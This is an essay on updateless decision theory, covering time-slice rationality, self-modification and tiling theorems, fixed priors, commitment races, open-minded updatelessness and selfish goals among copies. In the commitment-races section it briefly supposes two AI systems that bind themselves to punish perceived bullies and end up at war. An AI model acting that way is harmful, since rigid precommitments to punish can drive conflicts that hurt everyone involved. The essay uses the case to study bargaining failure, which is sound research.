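Someone could also agree that the earlier self should make the change but deny that the later self owes her anything. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends this position using Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality (2015). On this view, you today and you tomorrow are different decision-makers who mostly share the same values but have different evidence, and no standpoint has authority over both. What you want today affects what is rational for you tomorrow only in the way that another person's wants might.

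A series of choices that is certain to make things worse is then like a bad result that two people produce together when neither fully controls it. When Beauty wakes up, she can only decide about the bet in front of her. If she thinks tails is likely enough, she should take the bet, whatever she did on Sunday.

DiGiovanni also doubts that people can satisfy the third premise, that the agent can change how its later self will decide, just by making up their minds. Suppose that before seeing the transparent boxes, you resolve to leave the $1,000. If the resolution binds you, you should make it, and you don't need UDT. But merely intending to leave the money doesn't bind you, and once you see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, leaving the $1,000 gains you nothing. You can't assume that you will leave it because you will recognize that this is rational, since whether it is rational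 is the point in dispute.

People do get their later selves to do unwelcome things, such as going to the gym or keeping a friend's secret when they could get away with telling it. But DiGiovanni thinks these cases work because something makes the action more attractive when the time comes, such as having already set out for the gym, or a guilty conscience. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up so much that he would feel worse about taking both boxes. Dai is more optimistic. Commenting on DiGiovanni's 2024 post, he suggested treating the conscious part of the mind as an agent that can change itself by adopting ideas, and pointed out that martyrs act on an ideology against their strongest instincts. How far people can do this is an empirical question, but a program that can rewrite its own code would have less trouble.

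The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a puzzle for anyone who accepts binding oneself in advance but rejects UDT. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict his behavior will rescue him only if he will pay once they reach the city. Carlsmith says that in the man's place, he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. The puzzle is why he wouldn't then just pay without the bomb.

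DiGiovanni answers by asking about your mother, who values your life as much as you do. Suppose she finds you safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless, and he demands that she burn $5. Why doesn't she just burn it? On the time-slice view, you are now in the same position as she is, because you are both glad of the rescue but can't make it any more likely. A follower of UDT thinks it still matters after the rescue that the driver's prediction was about you and not about your mother.

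A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested that a time-slice reasoner could keep part of functional decision theory. She could take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she can't see inside the closed box and her choice is evidence of what it contains. She would depart from UDT once she could see the contents, or once the mugger's coin had landed.

The case for binding also doesn't apply if no earlier self existed. In the version of Sleeping Beauty with created copies, nobody exists before the coin toss, so nobody meets the first premise, that the agent expects to learn something and then choose. DiGiovanni objects that people still use sure losses to argue about what such copies should believe. He adds that he himself was never waiting to learn whether he would exist. Armstrong dealt with this gap by adding a principle that copies should decide alike however their situations came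 about, but the self-modification argument doesn't justify that principle, so it needs a separate defence.

The same limit applies if self-modification is the only justification for UDT. Benja Fallenstein, who proposed the simplified version of UDT, wrote a post titled "Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory". This justification covers an agent only from the moment it could have modified itself. It supports following the probabilities the agent had then, but gives no reason to follow a prior that nobody ever held.

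Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, gives a different defense of UDT in *Coherent Care*. He objects to treating each moment of choice as a separate recipient of advice. In his view, something is an agent because its many parts serve shared purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through water or a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions should also serve shared purposes, he argues, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other.

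This is a good reason not to treat one person as several strangers. But Demski concedes that it doesn't always favor UDT. An agent might care only about what happens in the real world, so its goals would depend partly on how the mugger's coin landed. Refusing to pay would then involve no conflict. He also concedes that UDT, unlike CDT and EDT, needs someone to supply a prior.

### The argument from most moments of agency

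In his 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai argued that the wish to stop updating would be common and have large effects. Suppose you expect your later self to update and so to act against your present preferences. You could commit to a list of actions now, but you can't foresee every situation, and your later self will have more time and computing power to work out what is best. Since you trust its reasoning but not its updating, you would rather change how it decides than fix its actions, so that it looks for the best policy by your present probabilities. Dai thought you would also remove any goals that would set it against you.

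An agent that stops updating passes this change on to all its later selves and to whatever they create. Dai inferred that most "agent-moments" in the universe (single moments at which an agent decides) will belong to agents that have stopped updating or never started. He wasn't sure what to conclude, but he found it strange that almost nobody will be updating on their own place in the world if doing so is correct.

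DiGiovanni replied that, given this explanation, it isn't surprising that the best thing for him to do differs from what most of those agents do. They don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and no predecessor has bound him. He also agreed that he should stop updating in future if this would serve his present aims. But he should then keep using the probabilities he has when he makes the change, which would already reflect everything he had learned, including evidence about which observer he is.

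DiGiovanni seems right that the rarity of updating alone gives him no reason to stop. Someone who never made a promise doesn't have to keep it just because most people in the room are keeping it. But Dai's argument also implies that capable agents tend to stop updating by their own choice. Dai conceded that the rarity of updating might be harmless, but he still saw a puzzle about which of one's past standpoints to adopt. Another reader asked why one's present self should get to lock itself in forever, and whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had that power.

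### Would an updateless agent stay updateless?

If agents adopt UDT, it matters whether they would keep it. Researchers call this the tiling problem, because a property that each version of an agent passes on to the next repeats over time like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent-moment as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones even when the possible modifications include some that would remove those properties. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls this a severe test that rules out many decision theories that would otherwise look good. CDT, for example, fails it in Newcomb's problem.

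In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would like to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on that observation and present their results as mathematical sketches.

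Their simplest theorem is about UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the agent's outward behavior. A fair world can include predictors that respond to what an agent would do, but not penalties for the language an agent's program is written in. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, if one policy has a robot rewire its own circuits, the other has the robot only pretend to, then act as the modified robot would have acted. Because the world is fair, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

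The proof is easy because the agent has already chosen every future action, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Real agents have to do new thinking when they face new situations, so Demski and colleagues want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says an agent should be able to trust a successor without knowing in advance what the successor will do.

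This leads them to Dai's 2009 version, UDT1.0, which chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. A UDT1.0 agent would have a reason to modify itself in cases like the numbered rooms, where it can get stuck with a poor combination of actions, so any theorem showing that it has no such reason must exclude those cases. One of their theorems excludes them simply by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action. They criticize this themselves, because the agent's trust in itself then rests entirely on a bold assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

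Their main theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones. Suppose the agent is responding to one observation and is considering an action that would force its response to another observation.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | The action forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't force a further modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying itself is worth the same as only appearing to do so and then giving the forced response anyway |
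| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "my half of the best pair of responses, whatever that is" as from the best pair itself |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response UDT1.0 picks for the other observation belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, but needn't know what UDT1.0 will pick |

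Under these assumptions, the agent can reason that modifying itself is worth no more than the best pair of responses it could give, and that this pair is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the other response to its later self. UDT1.0 will pick that response anyway, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. It reaches this conclusion by reasoning about how it decides, without predicting its later action.

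Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe, but expect that they could be relaxed. They are more concerned about the agent's faith in the best pair. It is like knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which nearly breaks the Vingean principle after all. The theorem also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to contradictions unless these probabilities are constructed carefully.

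Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that an agent already following UDT1.0 won't strictly prefer to abandon it, though it might be indifferent. It doesn't show that an agent that updates would adopt UDT1.0. That still requires the self-modification argument, which has limits in cases involving predictions already made and selves that never existed.

The theorems also leave out most logical uncertainty. Logical induction, a leading account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, allows an agent's early probabilities to be almost anything, because the agent hasn't had time to think. An agent that always acted on those early probabilities would do very badly. The paper's goal is an agent that uses its later thinking whenever this helps, and its example is a mugger whose coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely.

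In their version, you lose $10 on heads if you pay, and get $100 on tails if you would have paid. You see several practice tosses before the toss that counts. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT1.1 uses them to estimate the coin's bias and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything you might have seen, UDT1.1 ignores the practice tosses and always pays. In each case, UDT1.1 treats the evidence as the predictor does. Demski and colleagues conjecture that an agent could treat the results of its own thinking similarly, but they haven't proved this, and it isn't yet clear what should count as an "observation" when an agent merely thinks for longer.

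A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the assumption about the best pair. If the agent's estimate of that pair's value can be wrong by up to ε, then modifying itself can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. For a suitable kind of learning agent, the error shrinks to zero on average over time. This result also requires that the agent's responses to different observations be independent in a certain sense, or that the agent meet other conditions, such as having to keep exploring its options.

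Demski has also tried to improve the theorems by letting different instances of UDT communicate. Demski (2025) records in his working notes that his first informal proof was wrong. He has since made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research training program, he describes a project on when one reasoner that updates should trust another. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

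## Would reflective agents end up with the same policy?

Agents that stopped updating could still disagree forever, because each would keep the probabilities it had when it stopped. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same beliefs and values. On Monday they both learn that a reliable predictor will toss a fair coin on Tuesday and then play the counterfactual mugging with each of them. The predictor will ask for $100 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails will pay $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on heads. Ann changes herself on Monday so that she never updates again. Bob makes the same change on Wednesday, after seeing that the coin landed heads.

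Ann pays because her prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2, which makes the expected value of a policy of paying $4,950. Bob refuses because his prior gives heads a probability of 1, so paying would only lose him $100. Neither has made a mistake by their own standards. If the predictor announces another toss for Friday, both will pay if that one lands heads. But if the predictor asked about Tuesday's coin every year, Ann would pay and Bob would refuse each time.

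The same goes for evidence about which observer one is. In the version of Sleeping Beauty with created copies, someone who cares about total winnings and keeps the prior of 1/2 will pay up to 2/3 of a pound for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. Suppose instead that each person wakes up, reasons like a thirder, and only then stops updating. Her fixed prior now gives tails a probability of 2/3, and she still counts two people's winnings if the coin landed tails. Buying at price x is worth

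⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3,

so she will pay up to 4/5. By the original prior she is counting the second person twice, but she has no reason to go back to that prior.

### Which past self to follow

Dai wondered why the time of the change should matter so much. In the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he imagined someone who can change how she decides but isn't yet sure that she should stop updating. She resolves that if she ever becomes sure, she will stop and go back to the prior she has today. Years later she becomes sure. She could keep her resolution, or she could reason that if she had known all this at fifteen, she would have made the same resolution about the prior she had then, and that only a historical accident prevented it. She might then act as if she had made that earlier resolution.

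There is no obvious reason for the regress to stop at fifteen, and if it continues far enough, it leads to a prior that nobody ever held. Dai said the answer would be obvious if our minds ran a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function, because under that theory we would keep the prior we have when we make the change. But he thinks the conscious mind runs on ideas, and he doesn't know which answer philosophy will eventually support.

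DiGiovanni replied that he has no mistake to correct. Someone choosing a plan before knowing who they were might prefer not to update on their place in the world, but he has never been in that position. To convince him that he is making a mistake now, a critic would have to show that he hasn't received the information he is updating on. He also doubted that returning to an old prior would achieve much. If the aim is to cooperate with people whose evidence is like his today, a decision he makes years later, with quite different evidence, may have little connection with theirs.

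This prevents the regress from starting, but it makes your policy depend on when you happened to think about decision theory. Bob refuses to pay only because he thought about it two days later than Ann.

People can have good reasons to defer to an earlier self. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz considers people whose evidence about their own position gets worse over time. He argues that they should keep the beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, because otherwise their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate and they could be vulnerable to simple Dutch books. But this is a reason to defer to an earlier self who knew more, and most people knew less when they were fifteen.

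### What a fixed prior costs

An early prior may be badly wrong, and an agent that never updates can't correct it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes a trade-off between learning and commitment. If you let your actions depend on what you learn, you can respond well to things you didn't foresee, but other people can exploit this. For example, someone who knows you will give in once you see a threat has a reason to threaten you.

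Yudkowsky objected that an agent following UDT never needs to stay ignorant, because for such an agent learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is choosing which facts to respond to. The prior has to determine this in advance, and different priors will lead to different choices. An agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

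*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) gives an example of a prior that permanently distorts an updateless agent's choices. Suppose the agent's prior includes a small chance that it will find itself in Lizard World, whose rulers value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. Say the chance is 1% and the reward is $1 million. Refusing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, so the agent refuses to pay muggers on Earth. It will still refuse after fifty years without seeing a lizard, because it never lowers the 1%. If it had updated on being on Earth before it stopped updating, it would pay.

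Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents can have the same problem. An agent whose prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples may never eat one. He thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems by giving such beings little weight. Demski answered that an agent that updates has more protection, because evidence can lower the probability it gives to the god, while an agent that follows UDT uses only the prior probability.

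Even a sensible prior can become hard to keep acting on. In another of Demski's cases, the predictor returns every week to ask for $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given you $10,000 each week that you would have paid. Under UDT, you pay every time. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

Demski suggests treating the two possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500, the predictor will come five times, and you want to maximize the product of your final wealth in the two worlds. Never paying leaves $500 in each, for a product of 250,000. Paying twice leaves $300 in this world and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million, the highest possible. Paying all five times leaves you with nothing in this world, so the product is zero. You therefore have a reason to pay sometimes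 but not every time, though Demski calls the idea hand-wavy. In a single mugging, the world that pays gets nothing back from the other world, so he has to assume that the payment is part of some larger bargain.

### Commitment races

An agent may stop updating too early because it fears committing too late. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver notices while he can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalized this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents feel pressure to do it while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that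 each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses a different standard of fairness, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

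Soto thinks it more likely than not that superintelligent agents won't all settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He isn't convinced that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the problem gets harder as the agents get smarter. Similarly, improving a Go program makes it easier for it to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

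Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are studying changes to how agents bargain that would leave every agent better off than its original strategy would. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) notes that the agents might not all prefer the same change, although DiGiovanni and colleagues have found conditions under which they would.

### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for an agent to stop updating without being stuck with an ignorant prior. It focuses on possibilities the agent hasn't thought of. When a new possibility occurs to an open-minded agent, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of that possibility, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from updating because the agent still ignores which possibilities its observations favor.

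For example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves after he drives straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. When he drives straight, it occurs to her that he might be crazy, meaning that he would drive straight whatever he predicted. If she should have given this a probability of c at the beginning, her original plan was worth −10c, since she crashes only if he is crazy. A plan to swerve if he drives straight was worth −1, because a sane predictor would foresee that and drive straight too. She should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks the two kinds of predictor deserved equal probability, c is 1/2 and she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would keep to her original plan and crash.

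However, a sane predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. He drives straight so that she will think of crazy predictors, and she then swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They think it is better to follow the best policy. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice loses no expected value in the relevant sense, because she judges her options by the prior she now endorses.

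This proposal could bring the policies of agents like Ann and Bob closer together where the agents differ only in what they have thought of. It won't make them agree unless they also share principles for setting a prior, and the proposal doesn't specify those principles.

### Facts that one learns by thinking

An agent can also stop updating on some kinds of facts but not others. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. Before you calculate the digit, you would want to be someone who pays, just as you would with a coin.

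But it is harder to ignore mathematical facts than observations. You can think about your policy for as long as you like without finding out how a coin landed, but working out a good policy can also reveal mathematical facts, including the digit. You can't avoid this by fixing your prior before you start to think, because your opinions about mathematics are then close to arbitrary. So you have to think for a while before you fix your prior, and nobody has a satisfactory rule for how long.

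It is also unclear what it would mean for a digit of pi to be different. We can describe a world in which the coin landed tails without contradiction, but we can't do the same for a world with a different digit of pi. One of Demski's readers leaned towards never paying in this case, for roughly that reason.

Demski and colleagues also describe a problem with the size of belief states. If an agent learns by thinking, it "observes" its own new state of belief, so its prior has to assign probabilities to its possible future states of belief. In logical induction, the agent assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement that lists all of those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules that would set the probabilities of these long statements, but the agent would also need sensible beliefs about what follows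 from each policy.

A reader of Soto's post suggested, as a compromise, that agents update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays muggers who use coins. It loses out when a mugger uses a digit of pi, but the reader doubted that such cases are common. Soto replied that the line between mathematical and empirical facts may not be sharp. He was more worried that other agents would reject the compromise if they saw an advantage in committing before doing the mathematics. The compromise seems reasonable for one agent, but that doesn't ensure that others will adopt it.

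### When the minority does better

In another case, which Dai calls 2TDT-1CDT, an agent has good reason not to adopt UDT at all. TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population in which most agents follow TDT or UDT and a few follow CDT. No agent can tell which theory another follows. The agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The table uses a standard set of payoffs and assumes that 90% of the agents follow UDT and cooperate.

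| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (UDT) | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Defect (CDT) | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

The UDT agents are right to cooperate by their own standards, because they expect to act alike and everyone would get 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents do better, and one that switched to UDT would see its average fall from 4.6 to about 2.7. The CDT agents therefore wouldn't want to switch, even though nobody is punishing anyone for following UDT. This is a counterexample to an important argument for UDT, that agents using other theories would want to change to it.

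One reader thought this was just an instance of a familiar advantage, which you have when others think your choice is correlated with theirs and you know that it isn't. Another suggested that it depends on group size, because if two groups can each coordinate among themselves, the smaller one gains by defecting. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical, since if most of the agents followed CDT, they would all defect, and a UDT minority would gain nothing.

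A later comment suggested that the same thing could happen among UDT agents alone. Suppose 10% of them live in red rooms and the rest in blue ones. If those in red rooms defect and the others cooperate, the red rooms average 4.6 and the blue rooms 2.7. The overall average is then 2.89, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. Whether the minority exploits the majority can again depend on when its members stopped updating. An agent that fixed its prior before learning the color of its room will cooperate in either color, because that gives the higher overall average, but one that fixed it after learning that its room is red may defect.

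Kosoy doubts that any theory could do best against everyone. In Chicken, any sane agent swerves if its opponent is a rock that can only go straight. If an ideal theory settled every game, two agents following it would have to share the advantage equally, so a rock would do better against such an agent than a second ideal agent would. Dai didn't think this removed the puzzle, because a rock isn't a decision theory that someone might consider adopting.

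In her own proposal, agents begin by demanding the best result they could get and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what its members ask for. An agent that lowers its demands slowly might go on defecting while the others cooperate, so a CDT agent could switch to a version of this theory without losing its advantage. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics works out. But how quickly an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior, so he wanted to know how it should choose that prior.

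### Is there a right prior?

Demski imagines that we are building a machine that follows UDT and already know exactly what it should value. We would want to give it our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be a catastrophe. We would want the machine to update on which one is right and then use it. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to endorse. He also thinks that some priors are better than others in a sense that goes beyond personal opinion. For him, a coin is fair if it naturally belongs to a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and show no other pattern he could exploit.

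Kosoy holds that the choice of prior is irreducibly subjective, but that the choice needn't matter much. She compares it to choosing a computer for measuring the length of programs, where a different choice changes the results only within limits. Similarly, she expects there to be a right family of priors, in which any two differ by at most some constant factor C in the probability they give to anything:

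μ ≤ C × ν and ν ≤ C × μ.

She would start an AI system meant to serve someone with a prior that favors simple hypotheses, and have it learn that person's own prior. She expects different reasonable measures of simplicity to lead to similar results. She asked Dai whether anything was missing from this picture.

A constant-factor difference between priors often stops mattering to agents that update once they have enough evidence, but it can matter forever to agents that don't update. If one such agent gives Lizard World a prior probability of 1% and another gives it 0.4%, their priors differ by a factor of only 2.5. But the first will always refuse the mugger, and the second will always pay, because its expected value is $4,000 if it refuses and about $4,930 if it pays.

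Dai had already told Kosoy that an arbitrary prior would be unsatisfying. A year later, in a comment under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he said he wasn't sure that the prior is subjective. He thought that finding out what our priors are and what they ought to be is part of philosophy.

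## What becomes of a goal that mentions "me"?

An updateless agent needs a utility function as well as a prior. In UDT, this function assigns a number to each complete history of the world, which leaves no place for one of the most common human goals, to do well oneself. A history can include the fact that the woman in bed 3 recovers from pneumonia, but not the further fact that she is me. An agent can therefore include the goal "that I survive" only by first replacing "I" with a description that picks someone out.

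In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical goals only by assuming that the agent has none. This assumption is built into the utility function, which takes as input world histories that don't mark anyone as "me". People seem to have indexical goals, and Dai listed what to do about them as an open problem.

### Replacing "me" with a description

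Armstrong imagines two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They use the same words, but they want different things because "my country" refers to a different country for each of them. Selfish copies are in the same position. Each wants everything for "me", so each would try to get any gain for herself.

Suppose a machine is going to duplicate Vera in her sleep, and her goal is to stay healthy. She could replace "me" in that goal with a description of her body, such as the one born in Lisbon on a certain day. Both women would then wake up wanting the original to be healthy, and the duplicate would give up her own medicine if the original needed it. Or Vera could refer to every instance of the program that her brain runs. Each woman would then care equally about both, and about any further copies that strangers might make. Or she could refer to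 whoever receives a certain input. If the input is a memory of going to sleep as Vera, this covers both women. If it is the sight of a "2" on the wall, it covers only the woman in room 2, and the woman in room 1 will care about the other woman's health and not her own.

The two women have the same utility function, so they rank all possible histories in the same order. Two women who were selfish in the ordinary sense would each put herself first, so they would disagree about which history is better. Putting a more detailed description in the utility function wouldn't make the two women selfish in this sense, because they would still share the function.

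One reader of Dai's 2023 post suggested giving priority to the agent's original instance, so that an instance unsure whether it is the original or a copy serves the original's interests. When someone objected that it isn't always clear which instance is the original, the reader proposed using whichever instance the original would have named as its successor in those cases. The reader thought such an agent could still count as selfish in the everyday sense. That seems true of the original, but a copy with this goal serves someone else's interests.

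A mind might not need a description of itself if it can point at itself. A reader of an earlier post by Dai compared this to a file offset, a number that gives the location of some data on a computer's disk. The number still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, but it leads to something else if you copy the number onto another computer. This explains how a creature could be selfish while knowing very little about itself. But if a machine duplicated Vera, each copy's pointer would refer to that copy, so the two Veras would wake up with different goals.

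### Three designs for a selfish agent

In that earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai asked how to program selfishness into an agent. He thought this might help explain what human selfishness is, and he found three possible designs.

A perception agent has a utility function that depends only on what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its future inputs and acts to maximize the reward in those inputs. A fixed-description agent has a utility function over world histories, and its designer writes a detailed description of the agent into that function at the start. A narrowing agent also has a utility function over world histories, but the function changes as the agent, which begins by caring about everyone, stops caring after each observation about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

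In an example of narrowing, eight identical people wake up in separate rooms. Each learns first whether her walls are red or blue, then whether her floor is wood or stone, and finally whether her door is on the left or the right. No two rooms match in all three respects. At first each person cares about all eight. After seeing her walls she cares about four people, after seeing her floor about two, and after seeing her door only about herself.

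Dai held that only the fixed-description agent is reflectively consistent, because the other two refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, the narrowing agent cares about its counterparts on both sides of the coin, so it values a policy of paying at $4,950. When it sees heads, it stops caring about anyone who saw tails, so the $10,000 has no value to it and paying is a pure loss. This happens even if its probabilities haven't changed. Expected utility multiplies a world's probability by its value, so setting the value to zero has the same effect as setting the probability to zero.

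The perception agent refuses because, once it has seen heads, it can no longer have any perceptions that include the $10,000. Before the toss, both agents would have wanted to turn themselves into agents that pay. The fixed-description agent has no such wish, because it counts the described person's money in both worlds, whatever it sees.

Some of Dai's readers doubted that AIXI has a definite answer to the mugging. One simplified AIXI to an agent that gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two environments, one for each side of the coin. That agent updates when it sees the coin and refuses to pay. Another reader replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate inputs, and that its answer depends on which programs we take to represent the story. A third pointed out that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can contain an accurate model of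 AIXI. An agent can apparently be completely selfish without being able to represent itself or its copies.

The fixed-description design doesn't fit people, because babies aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Dai thought it plausible that humans are perception agents or narrowing agents, or that they began that way and have since changed themselves into fixed-description agents. One reader saw no mystery in selfishness, since each person's nerves connect them only to their own pleasures and pains. Dai answered that this is the perception design, which has the problems he had described. Another reader argued that if agents start with random preferences, evolution will mostly preserve those that happen to look after themselves. Dai agreed that if we are selfish, evolution made us so, but he wanted to know what decision procedure it had given us and what this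 implies about what our values are or should be.

One reader proposed repairing the narrowing agent by having its programmer give it a permanent goal called "selfishness" and leave it to find out what that goal involves. An observation would then tell the agent more about whose interests it serves, without changing the goal. The agent wouldn't want to freeze its current values, because it would only be preserving a guess. The reader concluded that this leads back to the fixed-description design. I think it also brings back what UDT was meant to avoid, since the agent needs a probability for each individual it might turn out to serve.

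### One unit for me or two for my copy

Another reader thought there might be no right answer to the counterfactual mugging, and asked whether the perception design faced any other objection. The reply was an example that needs no predictor. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

Suppose you know that the copy in the left-hand bed will choose between keeping one unit and giving the other copy two, and you think you are equally likely to wake up in either bed. Before the copying, you expect 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser keeps and 1/2 × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives, so you want the chooser to give. Then you wake up on the left. You have learned only which bed is yours, but keeping now gets you one unit and giving gets you nothing, so you keep.

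An egoist who foresees this will want to become a different kind of agent before the copying. The chooser's action then depends on how the egoist describes the person it cares about.

| Goal fixed before the copying | If the original chooses | If the duplicate chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The original's pleasure | Keeps 1 | Gives 2 |
| The pleasure of both copies | Gives 2 | Gives 2 |
| The pleasure of whoever gets to choose | Keeps 1 | Keeps 1 |

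All three goals are stable, because the agent wants the same thing before and after the copying. But the last goal is very odd, because an agent who has it goes to sleep caring only about whichever of her successors is later put in charge. So reflective consistency alone doesn't make a goal sensible.

If the agent fixes its goal only after the copying, the copy that chooses will define "me" as itself alone and keep one unit rather than give its twin two. It will then be consistent. If it gets the same offer every day for a hundred days, it will collect 100 units and turn down 200 for its twin, however often it reconsiders. An agent that had decided the night before the copying to care about both copies would have produced the 200 instead.

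The conflict also depends on what the egoist expects to become. Suppose she adopts a sum of her two successors' pleasures, weighted by her probability of becoming each of them. If she gives probability w to waking up as the chooser, keeping is worth w and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so she prefers keeping whenever w is above 2/3. If she is sure that she will remain the original, and knows that the original will choose, she wants the single unit both before and after the copying, so she has no reason to change herself. An egoist who does change herself makes her probabilities of being one copy or the other a permanent part of her values.

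### What a selfish person should pay

In Armstrong's version of Sleeping Beauty with created copies, people who care about everyone's total winnings will pay up to £2/3 for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, and people who care about the average will pay up to £1/2. The right price for selfish people is harder to determine.

Armstrong at first said 1/2, because he thought selfish people were in the same position as averagers. If everyone gets £1, both count it as a gain of £1, however many people there are. The LessWrong contributor Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, and argued for 2/3 with a story about gnomes.

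Two cells each contain a gnome before anyone tosses the coin. On heads, a person appears in one cell and the other stays empty. On tails, a person appears in each. A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in, and it takes on the goals of any person who appears beside it. For the gnome there are four equally likely cases, and it has company in three of them, two of which are tails. If it advises its person to pay x, the expected result is

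¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

so it should advise paying up to 2/3. The gnome was always going to exist, so when it sees a person it can update in the ordinary way. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore its advice.

But gnomes can also give bad advice. Suppose the people add up everyone's winnings. A gnome that sees a person becomes 2/3 confident of tails, counts two winners on tails, and values the ticket at ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x). It therefore advises paying up to 4/5. The gnome makes the same mistake as the agent in the green rooms, who counted the same people twice.

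The commenter lackofcheese explained why the gnome goes wrong here but not in the selfish case. Someone who adds up winnings cares about what happens on heads even if she is not the person who exists. The gnome in the empty cell doesn't care, because it has no goal. If we make it care, its first term becomes ¼ × (−x) instead of zero, and the price falls back to 2/3. A selfish person has nothing at stake in a world where she doesn't exist, so the two gnomes agree with each other and with her. According to lackofcheese, you should follow a gnome's advice if it values every possible world as you do and you know nothing that it doesn't.

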